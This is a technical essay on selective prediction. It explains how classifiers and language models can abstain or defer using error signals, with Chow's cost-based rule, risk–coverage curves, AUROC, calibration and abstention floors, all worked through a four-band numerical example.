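# Designing abstention and deferral policies from imperfect signals of model error

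## What a system that can decline to answer consists of

Selective prediction is the part of machine learning concerned with models that may withhold an answer. An ordinary classifier or language model returns an answer for every input, including those on which it is likely to be wrong. A selective system answers some inputs and either refuses the others or sends them to somebody else. The idea, known earlier as prediction with a reject option, goes back at least to 1957, when Chi-Keung Chow published a paper on machines that recognise characters. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that it is useful in practice because the remaining answers contain fewer mistakes and people have to look at only a small number of cases.

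Mail sorting at the US Postal Service is an everyday example. A machine at the plant scans the envelope, reads the address and looks it up in a database of valid addresses. If it finds a match, it prints a barcode and the letter moves on. Otherwise, it sends an image of the address to an encoding center, where an operator types it in, and the result goes back to the plant. Srihari and Setlur report in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* that the machines encoded 35% of this mail in 1996 and 90% in 2004. By 2024 they could read about 99% of addresses, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), but the one remaining encoding center, in Salt Lake City, still received about 2.3 million images a day.

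The sorting line has the four parts that any such system needs: a model, an error signal, a threshold and a fallback. The model produces the answer; here, it is the address reader. An error signal is any number computed for an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The postal signal is crude, since it reflects little more than whether the lookup found a single match. An envelope marked 123 Main St, in a town with both a 123 Main St N and a 123 Main St S, produces two matches and is doubtful even if the machine read every character correctly. The threshold is the highest value of the signal at which the system still uses the model's answer. The fallback handles the cases above the threshold; here, it is the operator at a keyboard.

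*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes the same system as a classifier, a confidence score and a rejection threshold, and omits the fallback. Most of the literature uses confidence scores, which are error signals with the sign reversed, so a high value means that the answer is probably right.

Models make errors for different reasons, and a given signal may detect only some of them. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the input does not determine the answer or the model has learned the wrong relation for that kind of input, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A signal that measures distance from the training data will detect novel inputs but miss ambiguous ones of a familiar kind. Signals also become available at different times. *Knowing When to Quit*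 (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for language models by whether they act on the question alone, partway through writing the answer, or once the answer is complete. Stopping early saves computation, but the question alone often gives little indication of where a particular attempt will fail.

### Abstention and deferral

In research on language models, "abstention" has a broad meaning. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "the refusal to answer a query", which includes refusing questions that nobody could answer and requests that would cause harm. A narrower sense is enough for a rule built on an error signal. Here, abstention means withholding the answer because the signal is too high, with no named alternative to supply one. Deferral means passing the case to a named alternative, such as a person or a stronger model. A post office would be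 abstaining if it returned illegible letters to the sender, and it defers when it sends the images to Salt Lake City instead. Davidov and colleagues use "abstention" for both, as many papers do.

Abstention and deferral need separate names because whoever takes over a case can also err. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. Passing those cases to a doctor would add errors if the doctor is even worse at them. The errors that still reach the user (the residual risk) come only from the model's answers under abstention, but under deferral they also include the mistakes of whoever took over the case.

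### Coverage, and two ways to count the errors that get through

Suppose a system faces N cases. If the model answered all of them, it would get W wrong. The rule lets n answers through, and w of those are wrong. Then:

- coverage = n / N, the share of all cases that the model answers itself
- base error rate = W / N, the share of answers that would be wrong if the model answered everything
- selective error = w / n, the share of wrong answers among the answers given
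- marginal error = w / N, the share of all cases, answered or not, in which the system gives a wrong answer

Marginal error is therefore coverage multiplied by selective error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses coverage and selective error for image classifiers, with "risk" as its term for error. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses the same pair for language models that check scientific claims. Traub and colleagues call marginal error the generalized risk. The Postal Service's 99% is its coverage, which is separate from its selective error, the share of machine-read letters that go to the wrong town.

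In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, so its base error rate is 20%. An error signal sorts the questions into four bands, from A (lowest signal) to D (highest). The three columns on the right show the result of accepting a band and every band above it in the table.

| Band | Questions | Wrong | Error rate within band | Coverage | Selective error | Marginal error |
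|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 2% | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| B | 300 | 30 | 10% | 70% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| C | 200 | 72 | 36% | 90% | 12.2% | 11% |
| D | 100 | 90 | 90% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Accepting A and B gives 700 answers, 38 of them wrong. Also accepting C adds 200 answers, 72 of them wrong. Where to stop depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Selective error is an average over all accepted answers, so it understates the risk for the least certain ones. With A and B accepted, the selective error is 5.4%, but a question in band B has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer.

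Marginal error can be small just because the system rarely answers. If wrong answers make up 5% of all cases, then 5% of the answers are wrong when the system answers everything, but 25% are wrong when it answers only a fifth of the cases. In Davidov and colleagues' results, Phi-3, a small language model, solved only 16% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. With a rule that abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, which gives a marginal error of 3.6% and a selective error of 36%. A system that never answers has a marginal error of zero and an undefined selective error.

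Selective error and marginal error are both useful. Traub and colleagues give the example of a patient whose scan the system has accepted, who needs the selective error because the system has already given an answer. Marginal error measures the risk before anyone knows which cases the rule will accept, and they recommend it for comparing methods.

### The risk–coverage curve, its area and AUROC

Loosening the threshold traces a curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective error on the vertical. In the example, selective error is 2% at 40% coverage, 5.4% at 70% and 12.2% at 90%. It reaches the base error rate of 20% when the system answers everything. A useless signal would give a flat line at 20%.

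The risk–coverage curve makes it possible to compare two signals on the same model. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They compared the network's score for its top class with the variation in that score when the network ran repeatedly with random parts of it disabled. At 60% coverage, the same network had an error of about 10% with the top-class score and more than 20% with the variation signal.

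Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets this area as the average selective error, with all coverages from zero to one weighted equally. The area is about 0.055 for the four bands, with questions in random order inside each band. A useless signal would score 0.20. A perfect signal, which ranked all 800 right answers ahead of all 200 wrong ones, would score 0.021 rather than zero, because only wrong answers are left to accept beyond 80% coverage.

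Traub and colleagues object that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. In a ranking of 1,000 answers, a wrong answer in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as one in 500th place, because it dominates the selective error when few answers have been accepted. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that one method had lower accuracy and a worse ranking than another but a better area, because the other method had a handful of errors at the top of its ranking, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. They propose plotting marginal error against coverage and taking the area under that curve, where an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in 500th.

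AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how the error signal orders the answers, regardless of coverage. It is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher error signal than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting one half. A random signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Each of the 90 wrong answers in D outranks the 790 right answers in the other bands and ties with the 10 in its own, so it scores 790 + 10/2 = 795. The same calculation gives 726 for each wrong answer in C, 527 in B and 196 in A. The total over all wrong answers is 141,200, so the AUROC is 141,200 / 160,000 = 0.8825.

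Traub and colleagues derive a formula that connects this number to the area under the marginal-error curve. With *acc* for the model's accuracy when it answers everything:

area = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

For the four bands this is 0.1175 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.0388. Of that, 0.02 would remain even under a perfect ranking, because the model gets a fifth of the questions wrong. The other 0.0188 comes from the signal's ranking mistakes. A useless signal would give 0.10. AUROC alone does not reflect the base error rate, and it can also give a misleading picture of how much coverage remains under a strict limit on errors.

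### Ranking and calibration

A threshold uses only the order of the scores. If the signal gave the four bands the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the curve, both areas and the AUROC would not change. A signal's ranking is how well it orders answers from most to least likely to be right. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on ranking when they use raw network scores that some researchers refuse to treat as probabilities, because selecting cases only requires scores that put them in a sensible order.

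Calibration is agreement between the stated probability of error and the observed frequency of error. The values 0.02, 0.10, 0.36 and 0.90 would be calibrated for these four bands. A signal that gave every question the value 0.20 would also be calibrated, since a fifth of the answers are wrong, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still misjudge many individual ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. One model, trained on explanations that a stronger model had written, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were right,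 fewer than if it had attempted every problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice, got 87.8% right.

Ranking cases well by their likelihood of error is enough to draw a risk–coverage curve and pick a point on it using labelled cases. Calibration matters when a rule compares the stated probability of error with a cost.

### Reasoning text as a place to look for errors

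Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is attractive as a source of error signals mainly because it, or at least a summary of it, comes with the answer. According to *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), commercial services do not expose the probabilities behind the reasoning, and asking the same question ten times to see whether the answers agree costs about ten times as much. The paper's method computes the ratio of hedging words such as "maybe" to signs of checking such as "let me check", and combines it with the confidence that the model states. Across seven models and three benchmarks, answers whose reasoning contained no hedging were right 96.1% of the time, though only a quarter of the questions produced such text. The full rule answered 71% of questions with 89.7% accuracy, a gain of 9.2 points, which puts the base error rate near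 20%. From the same base error rate, the signal in the four-band table leaves 5.4% of answers wrong at 70% coverage, compared with about 10% for *SELFDOUBT*.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) notes that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for a correct final answer and not for valid steps, and that researchers dispute whether the steps faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper's method therefore ignores what the text means and tracks the model's uncertainty at each token, the word or word-piece it writes next. The shape of that track over the whole text predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.807, reached on grade-school mathematics, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

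## The best rule when the probability of error is known

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. A read head turns the shape of each character into an electrical signal, which the machine samples as a list of voltages. Worn print and electrical noise distort the voltages, so the same list can fit more than one character. The machine must either name a character or reject the item.

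Chow assumed that the designer knows how common each character is and how likely it is to produce any given list of voltages. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each character once the voltages are measured. The machine's best guess is the most probable character, and the chance that this guess is wrong, called the conditional risk, is one minus that character's probability. In the four-band example, the conditional risk is 2% for a question in band A, 10% in B, 36% in C and 90% in D. Real systems can only estimate this risk, and Chow wrote that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain, so the known case describes an ideal system.

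### Comparing two costs

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 5, abstaining costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. For a case with conditional risk r, answering costs 5r on average and abstaining costs 1. Answering is cheaper when 5r < 1, which means r < 0.2. The total cost is a sum over cases, and the decision on one case does not affect the cost of another, so making the cheaper choice every time gives the lowest total. In general:

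answer if r < (cost of abstaining) / (cost of a wrong answer)

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also allowed for a cost of right answers, which the designer subtracts from both the top and the bottom of the ratio. (The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both of his papers.)

With a ratio of 0.2, the rule accepts bands A and B and abstains on C and D. The totals for the 1,000 questions confirm that this is the cheapest choice:

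| Bands accepted | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A | 8 | 600 | 40 + 600 = 640 |
| A and B | 38 | 300 | 190 + 300 = 490 |
| A to C | 110 | 100 | 550 + 100 = 650 |
| All | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

Applying the ratio to the selective error is an easy mistake. Accepting A, B and C gives a selective error of 12.2%, well below 20%, but the system should abstain on C. Answering C's 200 questions gives a total loss of 360, compared with 200 for abstaining. The average is low because of A and B, which the system could answer without accepting C.

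The best rule never abstains if the penalty for abstaining is too high. With two possible answers, the more probable one is wrong at most half the time, so the limit is half the penalty for an error. With ten numerals, the limit is nine tenths of that penalty. When the two kinds of error made by a yes-or-no classifier have different penalties, the limit is their product divided by their sum, as Pietraszek (2005) showed in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed case, abstaining is never worthwhile when its penalty is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

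Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on how often such a rule abstains. Every rejected case has a conditional risk of at least the threshold, so answering the rejected cases would add at least threshold × rejection rate to the error rate. That amount can't exceed the base error rate. A model with a base error rate of 5% and a threshold of 0.2 therefore abstains on at most 25% of cases, whatever the distribution of its signal. For the four bands the limit is 100%, so it doesn't restrict the abstention rate.

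### Computing the error rate from the rejection rate

Chow's 1970 paper adds a relation between errors and rejections. Let t be the threshold, R(t) the share of all cases that the system rejects, and E(t) the marginal error. If the designer lowers the threshold slightly from t, the newly rejected cases all have a conditional risk of about t. Rejecting 100 of them therefore prevents about 100t errors. In symbols:

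dE/dR = −t, and so E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

The minus sign is needed because the rejection rate falls as the threshold rises. On the four bands, the system starts by rejecting everything. When the threshold passes 0.02, the rejection rate drops by 0.40 and the marginal error rises by 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. Passing 0.10 adds 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030, passing 0.36 adds 0.072, and passing 0.90 adds 0.090. The running totals are 0.8%, 3.8%, 11% and 20%, which match the marginal errors found by counting wrong answers.

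This calculation doesn't require anyone to check answers, which appealed to Chow because finding a misread character usually takes a human inspector, while the machine can count its own rejections. But the result is accurate only if the conditional risks are. If the true error rate in band A were 6%, the calculation would still give a marginal error of 0.8% for accepting A, when the real figure would be 2.4%. Chow suggested measuring the real tradeoff on labelled data, comparing it with the calculated one, and revising the assumed probabilities if the two disagree.

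The relation also explains why removing the last errors means losing so many right answers. Rejecting band D prevents 90 errors and loses 10 right answers. Also rejecting C prevents 72 more errors and loses 128 more right answers, and adding B prevents 30 more errors and loses 270 more right answers.

One of Chow's examples shows the same pattern with a continuous signal. Two classes are equally common, and a single measurement follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in each. The best rule rejects any measurement too close to the midpoint between the two class averages. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, answering everything gives an error rate of 15.9%. At a threshold of 0.2, Chow's formulas give a rejection rate of 33% and a marginal error of 4.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the rejection rate to 52% but reduces the marginal error only to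 1.8%.

### Two formulations without a cost of abstaining

In Pietraszek's simulations, the assumed penalties for abstaining strongly affected how many cases the classifier left undecided. He proposed two formulations that don't need them. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer sets a limit on selective error and looks for the highest coverage. In the bounded-abstention model, the designer sets a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest selective error. Chow had already solved a version of the second in 1957 by proving which rule makes the fewest errors at a fixed rejection rate.

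Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the same form of rule solves both of these problems and the cost-based one. The system answers when the conditional risk is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and answers with a fixed probability when it equals the threshold. The three formulations differ only in the threshold and that probability.

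A rule that abstains on a safer question while answering a riskier one can't be the best. Suppose a rule answers a question with a 36% chance of error and abstains on one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.26. The new rule is therefore better if the designer has fixed the coverage, and if the designer has fixed the selective error instead, having fewer errors leaves room to answer more questions.

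The same argument works when a system has only an error signal. The answer to each question in band B is either right or wrong, but a system given only the band has to treat all 300 questions alike. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states that, among rules that use only the signal and keep to the error limit, a threshold on the calibrated signal abstains least.

### What happens exactly at the threshold

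With a 5% limit on selective error, accepting only band A is stricter than necessary (2%), and accepting all of A and B exceeds the limit (5.4%). The best rule therefore accepts all of A and part of B.

Each question in A has a 2% chance of error, 3 points below the 5% limit, so the 400 questions in A should produce 400 × 0.03 = 12 fewer errors than the limit allows. Each question in B has a 10% chance of error, 5 points above the limit, and so uses up 0.05 of that margin. The system can therefore accept 12 / 0.05 = 240 of the 300 questions in B. It then answers 640 questions, a coverage of 64%, and expects 8 + 24 = 32 errors, exactly 5%.

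The threshold here is a conditional risk of 10%, twice the 5% limit on selective error. A designer who mistook the limit for the threshold would reject every question with more than a 5% chance of error. Only A would be accepted, and coverage would be 40%.

The signal can't distinguish the questions in B from one another, so the system answers each with probability 0.8. The 5% is then an expected value, and the rate in a particular batch can be higher or lower. Two questions with the same signal can also get different treatment, which may be hard to explain to the people who asked them. The cost-based model never needs to randomize, because answering and abstaining are equally good at its threshold and the system can treat every question there the same way.

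Chow gave an extreme example in 1970. Two classes overlap in one region, where the better guess is wrong a third of the time, and everywhere else the answer is certain. Without randomization, a rule can only reject nothing and get 12.5% of all cases wrong, or reject the whole region, which contains 37.5% of cases, and make no errors. Any result in between requires random choices inside the region.

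According to *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019), randomization usually makes little difference in practice, because few cases fall exactly on the threshold when the signal varies continuously. It matters for coarse signals, such as four bands or a confidence that a model states in round numbers. Pietraszek's prototype avoided random choices by interpolating between thresholds, which gave more stable results. A second signal that separated safer from riskier questions within B would be better still.

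### A score that only has to get the order right

The swap argument depends only on the order of the cases by conditional risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* therefore defines a proper uncertainty score as one that preserves this order, so that a case with a lower conditional risk than another also has a lower score. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are a proper score for the four bands. A score that gave B and C the same value would not be proper, even if that value were their correct average error rate, 102 / 500 = 20.4%.

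A proper score is enough to solve either bounded problem. If an error costs 5 and abstaining costs 1, the cost-based rule also requires knowing the score at which the probability of error passes 20%.

### Choosing a formulation and stating the costs

The choice of formulation often depends on the practical constraint. Pietraszek suggests bounded abstention when a person or a slower classifier handles the rejected cases and has limited time. If 1,000 questions arrive each day and the staff can take 200, coverage must be at least 80%. The best rule then accepts A, B and half of C, with a selective error of 9.3%. This figure excludes any mistakes the staff make. He suggests bounded improvement for a medical test that must reach a stated level of error with as few undecided patients as possible. The cost-based model suits cases where both costs are known and in the same unit, such as money.

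The formulations also behave differently when the cases get harder. Suppose the bands keep their error rates but their sizes change from 400, 300, 200 and 100 questions to 200, 300, 300 and 200. If the designer works out each rule again for the new mix, the results are:

| What the designer fixes | Original mix | Harder mix |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of 5 and 1 | 70% coverage, 5.4% selective error | 50% coverage, 6.8% selective error |
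| Selective error of at most 5% | 64% coverage, 5% selective error | 32% coverage, 5% selective error |
| Coverage of at least 80% | 80% coverage, 9.3% selective error | 80% coverage, 17.8% selective error |

A fixed coverage keeps the workload steady but lets the error rate nearly double. Although it is the easiest of the three to plan staffing around, it is a poor choice if wrong answers do serious harm. A fixed error limit protects the users who get an answer, but it halves the number of answers. Under fixed costs, the threshold stays the same while coverage and the error rate both change.

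The cost-based model requires someone to specify the costs. Franc and Prusa mention that the cost of rejection is hard to define in medical diagnosis. A missed tumor and an hour of a doctor's time have no obvious common unit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that the cost is also not straightforward to specify for systems that compare two items and may decline to rank them, so it uses bounded abstention instead.

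Some errors are also more serious than others. Chow pointed out in 1957 that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. Suppose that the first mistake has a loss of 2, the second a loss of 5 and a rejection a loss of 1. If the machine is about to print an asterisk and there is a 30% chance that the character is really a four, the expected loss is 0.6 and it should go ahead. If it is about to print a nine with the same 30% chance, the expected loss is 1.5 and it should reject the item. The threshold therefore applies to the expected loss of the answer rather than to the probability of error alone.

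A designer who sets an error limit or a minimum coverage doesn't have to state how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, but the choice still implies a ratio. On the original four bands, the 5% error limit puts the threshold at a conditional risk of 10%, which treats a wrong answer as ten times as bad as an abstention. The 80% coverage requirement puts it at 36%, which implies a ratio of only 2.8. If one of these ratios seems absurd, the designer has a reason to change the limit. The ratio may not have to be very precise, since any value between 2.8 and 10 leads to accepting exactly bands A and B. With a finer signal, small changes in the ratio would move some cases across the threshold.

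## How much coverage an imperfect error signal costs

Chow's rule needs the conditional risk of each answer, but a deployed system only has an estimate of it. For a classifier, the usual estimate is one minus the highest class probability the model reports. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a threshold on this estimate is optimal if the reported probabilities equal the true ones. If they don't, the system answers some questions it should have abstained on and abstains on others it should have answered.

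### Mistakes near the threshold are cheap

Let r be the true conditional risk of an answer, r̂ the estimate and t the threshold. To keep the formula short, let a wrong answer cost 1, so that abstaining costs t. Answering then costs r on average. If the estimate leads to the wrong choice, the extra cost is the difference between the two, |r − t|. If r and r̂ are on the same side of the threshold, the system makes the right choice and the error in the estimate costs nothing. The regret, meaning the average extra cost per case, is therefore:

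regret = average over all cases of |r − t| where the two decisions differ, and 0 where they agree

In the four-band example, a wrong answer costs 5 and abstaining costs 1, so the threshold t is 0.2, and each wrong decision about a question with true risk r adds 5 × |r − t| to the total cost. If the signal puts the risk in band B at 0.25 when it is really 0.10, the system abstains on 300 questions it should answer. This adds 5 × 0.10 × 300 = 150, raising the total from 490 to 640, as in the earlier cost table. Putting band D at 0.15 instead of 0.90 would add 5 × 0.70 × 100 = 350, although D is the smallest band. But wrongly answering 200 questions with a true risk of 0.21 would add only 10.

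When the two decisions differ, the threshold lies between r̂ and r, so |r − t| can't be larger than |r̂ − r|. The regret is therefore never more than the average absolute error of the estimate. It can be much less, because many wrong estimates are still on the same side of the threshold as r.

A classifier with inaccurate probabilities can also choose the wrong class, which matters even when answering was right. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) gives an upper bound on the regret that covers both problems. One term contains the same distance from the threshold, and the other grows with the error in the class probabilities among the accepted cases.

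### When one threshold is not enough

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's single threshold may not give the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the paper's example, two classes overlap along one measurement. The estimates are accurate where the classes are well separated, but in the overlap they are too high for the first class and too low for the second. A single threshold then accepts some doubtful cases of the first class and rejects some safe cases of the second. A stricter threshold would reject those doubtful cases, but also more of the safe ones. The paper's remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class.

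The same signal value can also correspond to different error rates on different topics. Suppose the signal is 0.10 for a group of history questions with a true error rate of 5% and for a group of law questions with a true error rate of 30%. No single threshold can accept the history questions and reject the law questions, but a separate threshold for each topic can.

Fumera and colleagues state that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold shared by all classes. This has to be true, because the class thresholds can all be equal. Their algorithm for choosing thresholds starts with no rejections and repeatedly raises whichever threshold gains the most accuracy per extra rejection, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best set. They tested it with two classifiers that sorted pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell,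 England, into five classes, such as potatoes and bare soil. With both classifiers, five thresholds gave higher accuracy than one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the peculiarities of a test set more closely than one can, so the advantage on new data is probably smaller.

### The least abstention that an error limit allows

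Even a perfect signal has to abstain on some questions if the base error rate is above the limit on selective error. Let b be the base error rate, α the limit and a the share of cases on which the system abstains. At best, every abstention removes a wrong answer. Wrong answers then make up b − a of all cases, and the system answers 1 − a of them. To keep within the limit, it needs:

(b − a) / (1 − a) ≤ α, and so a ≥ (b − α) / (1 − α)

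In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Varun Kotte recommends computing this abstention floor before choosing a signal or a method, because no signal or method can achieve a lower abstention rate.

For the four bands with a 5% limit, the floor is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 15.8%. A perfect signal could therefore answer 842 of the 1,000 questions, with 42 wrong. The best rule for the actual signal answers 640 and abstains on 36%. The signal's imperfect ranking thus costs 20.2 percentage points of coverage, or 202 questions. The cost depends heavily on the limit:

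| Limit on selective error | Abstention floor | Abstention with the four bands | Cost of the imperfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 11.1% | 17.7% | 6.6 points |
| 5% | 15.8% | 36% | 20.2 points |
| 2% | 18.4% | 60% | 41.6 points |
| 1% | 19.2% | 100% | 80.8 points |

When the limit tightens from 5% to 1%, the floor hardly changes, but the coverage lost to the imperfect signal quadruples. At 1% the system can't answer anything, because even band A contains 2% wrong answers and the signal doesn't separate them from the correct ones. A signal can therefore seem nearly perfect at a loose limit and still be useless at a strict one.

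Kotte also applies the floor to tasks where an answer can be partly right, such as listing the people, places and organizations that a text mentions. The loss is then one minus the F1 score, which combines the share of the names that the model found with the share of its finds that were correct. The average loss replaces the base error rate, so a more accurate model can lower the floor but a better signal can't. On CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24, and one with 3 billion had 0.42. With a limit of 0.10, the floors are 15.6% and 35.6%.

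Partial credit also adds a second reason to abstain. Kotte splits the lowest possible abstention into three parts:

abstention = floor + dispersion gap + ordering gap

The dispersion gap appears when too few answers are completely wrong, because the floor is calculated as if every abstention removed a completely wrong answer. In one of Kotte's examples, losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the limit on average loss is 0.25. The floor is 33.3%, but even with a perfect ranking, half of the answers have to be discarded, because the better half has an average loss of 0.25. The dispersion gap is 16.7 points. When every answer is either completely right or completely wrong, this gap is zero.

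The ordering gap is the abstention that results from the signal's ranking. It accounts for all 20.2 points in the four-band example. In the example with evenly spread losses, a signal unrelated to the loss would have an ordering gap of 50 points because the system would have to abstain on everything.

Combining signals can reduce the ordering gap, but the gains may be small. Kotte combined several signals by logistic regression, which raised AUROC in 23 of 34 settings, with an average gain of 0.004 across all 34. The combination never made a statistical guarantee possible in a setting where none of the individual signals did.

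### The gap from a perfect ranking

The ordering gap compares coverage at a fixed error limit. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) instead compares accuracy at fixed coverage. The upper bound is the accuracy of the accepted answers under a perfect signal. If a model's accuracy is *acc* when it answers everything, this bound is 1 until coverage reaches *acc*. Beyond that point only wrong answers are left to accept, so the bound at coverage c is *acc* / c. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) points out that a signal can reach this bound by completely separating right answers from wrong ones. The selective-classification gap is the bound minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage.

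For the four bands, the gap in risk between the actual signal and a perfect one is 2 percentage points at 40% coverage, 5.4 at 70%, 9.3 at 80% and 1.1 at 90%. It is zero at 100%, where every case is accepted and the ranking no longer matters. The average gap over all coverages is about 0.034 (3.4 points), which is the area under the risk–coverage curve (0.055) minus the area for a perfect signal (0.021).

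Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: questions with no certain answer given the input, models too weak to find the best answer, signals that rank answers badly, statistical noise from small samples, and a combined category for imperfect training and changes in the data. They define a term for each source and state that the gap is at most the sum of the terms.

The inequality fails as printed. A counterexample is a model that always answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions whose right answer is "yes" 30% of the time, whatever the input. The model is right 30% of the time on every input. At 20% coverage, the perfect-ordering bound is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7. The term for inherent uncertainty is 0.3, because the best guess, "no", is wrong 30% of the time. The term for a weak model compares the probability that the model is right with the probability that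 the answer is "yes". Both are 0.3, so this term is zero. The ranking term is also zero, since every answer is equally risky. Without sampling noise or changes in the data, the terms add up to 0.3, which is less than the gap. If the weak-model term instead compared the model's accuracy with that of the best guess, 0.7, it would be 0.4, and the total would equal the gap.

The five sources are still a useful list of things to check, but their terms don't form a reliable budget. An exact split has two parts:

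gap = (accuracy when ranking by true risk − accuracy when ranking by the signal) + (perfect-ordering bound − accuracy when ranking by true risk)

The first part is the ranking regret. Suppose the error rates of the four bands are the true risks and a faulty signal swaps B and C. At 60% coverage, the system accepts A and C and makes 80 errors in 600 answers. If it ranked by true risk, it would accept A and two thirds of B and make 28 errors. With a perfect signal, it would make none. Bad ranking causes 52 of the 80 errors. The other 28 would remain even with the correct order, and reducing them takes a better model or more information about each question. In the always-"yes" example, the ranking regret is zero and the second part accounts for the entire 0.7.

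Nobody knows the true risks, so the ranking regret is hard to measure directly. Rabanser and Papernot instead train a small second network to predict the first network's errors from its internal features, and compare its forecasts with the first network's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, the second network added little. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it forecast errors much better than the ordinary top-class score, but hardly better than the combined score of five separately trained networks. A clear improvement shows that a better ranking is possible, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists, because the second network may be too weak.

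Their experiments on language models also suggest that the gap depends on accuracy and question difficulty. They tested two sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. They attribute this difference to inherent uncertainty. But they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed, which also partly sorts them by difficulty for the model, so a hard question with a clear answer could end up in the noisiest quarter.

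### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

Recalibration adjusts a signal so that its values match observed error rates. The usual methods use labelled cases to fit a function from old values to new ones. If that function is strictly increasing, the order of the answers stays the same, so the selective error and the selective-classification gap at any given coverage don't change.

Recalibration is still useful when the rule compares the signal with a cost. Suppose the signal gives the four bands risks of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.2, the system answers cases in band C when it should not, and the total cost is 650 instead of 490. Recalibrating the values to 0.02, 0.10, 0.36 and 0.90 fixes this. A designer could get the same result without recalibrating by measuring selective error on labelled cases and using it to pick the threshold. Neither method would help if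 the signal ranked B and C in the wrong order.

Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning groups similar values and gives each group its average error rate. If it merged bands B and C, the new value of 20.4% would be perfectly calibrated. But with a 5% limit, the system could then accept only A and about 78 of the 500 merged questions, so coverage would drop from 64% to 47.8%.

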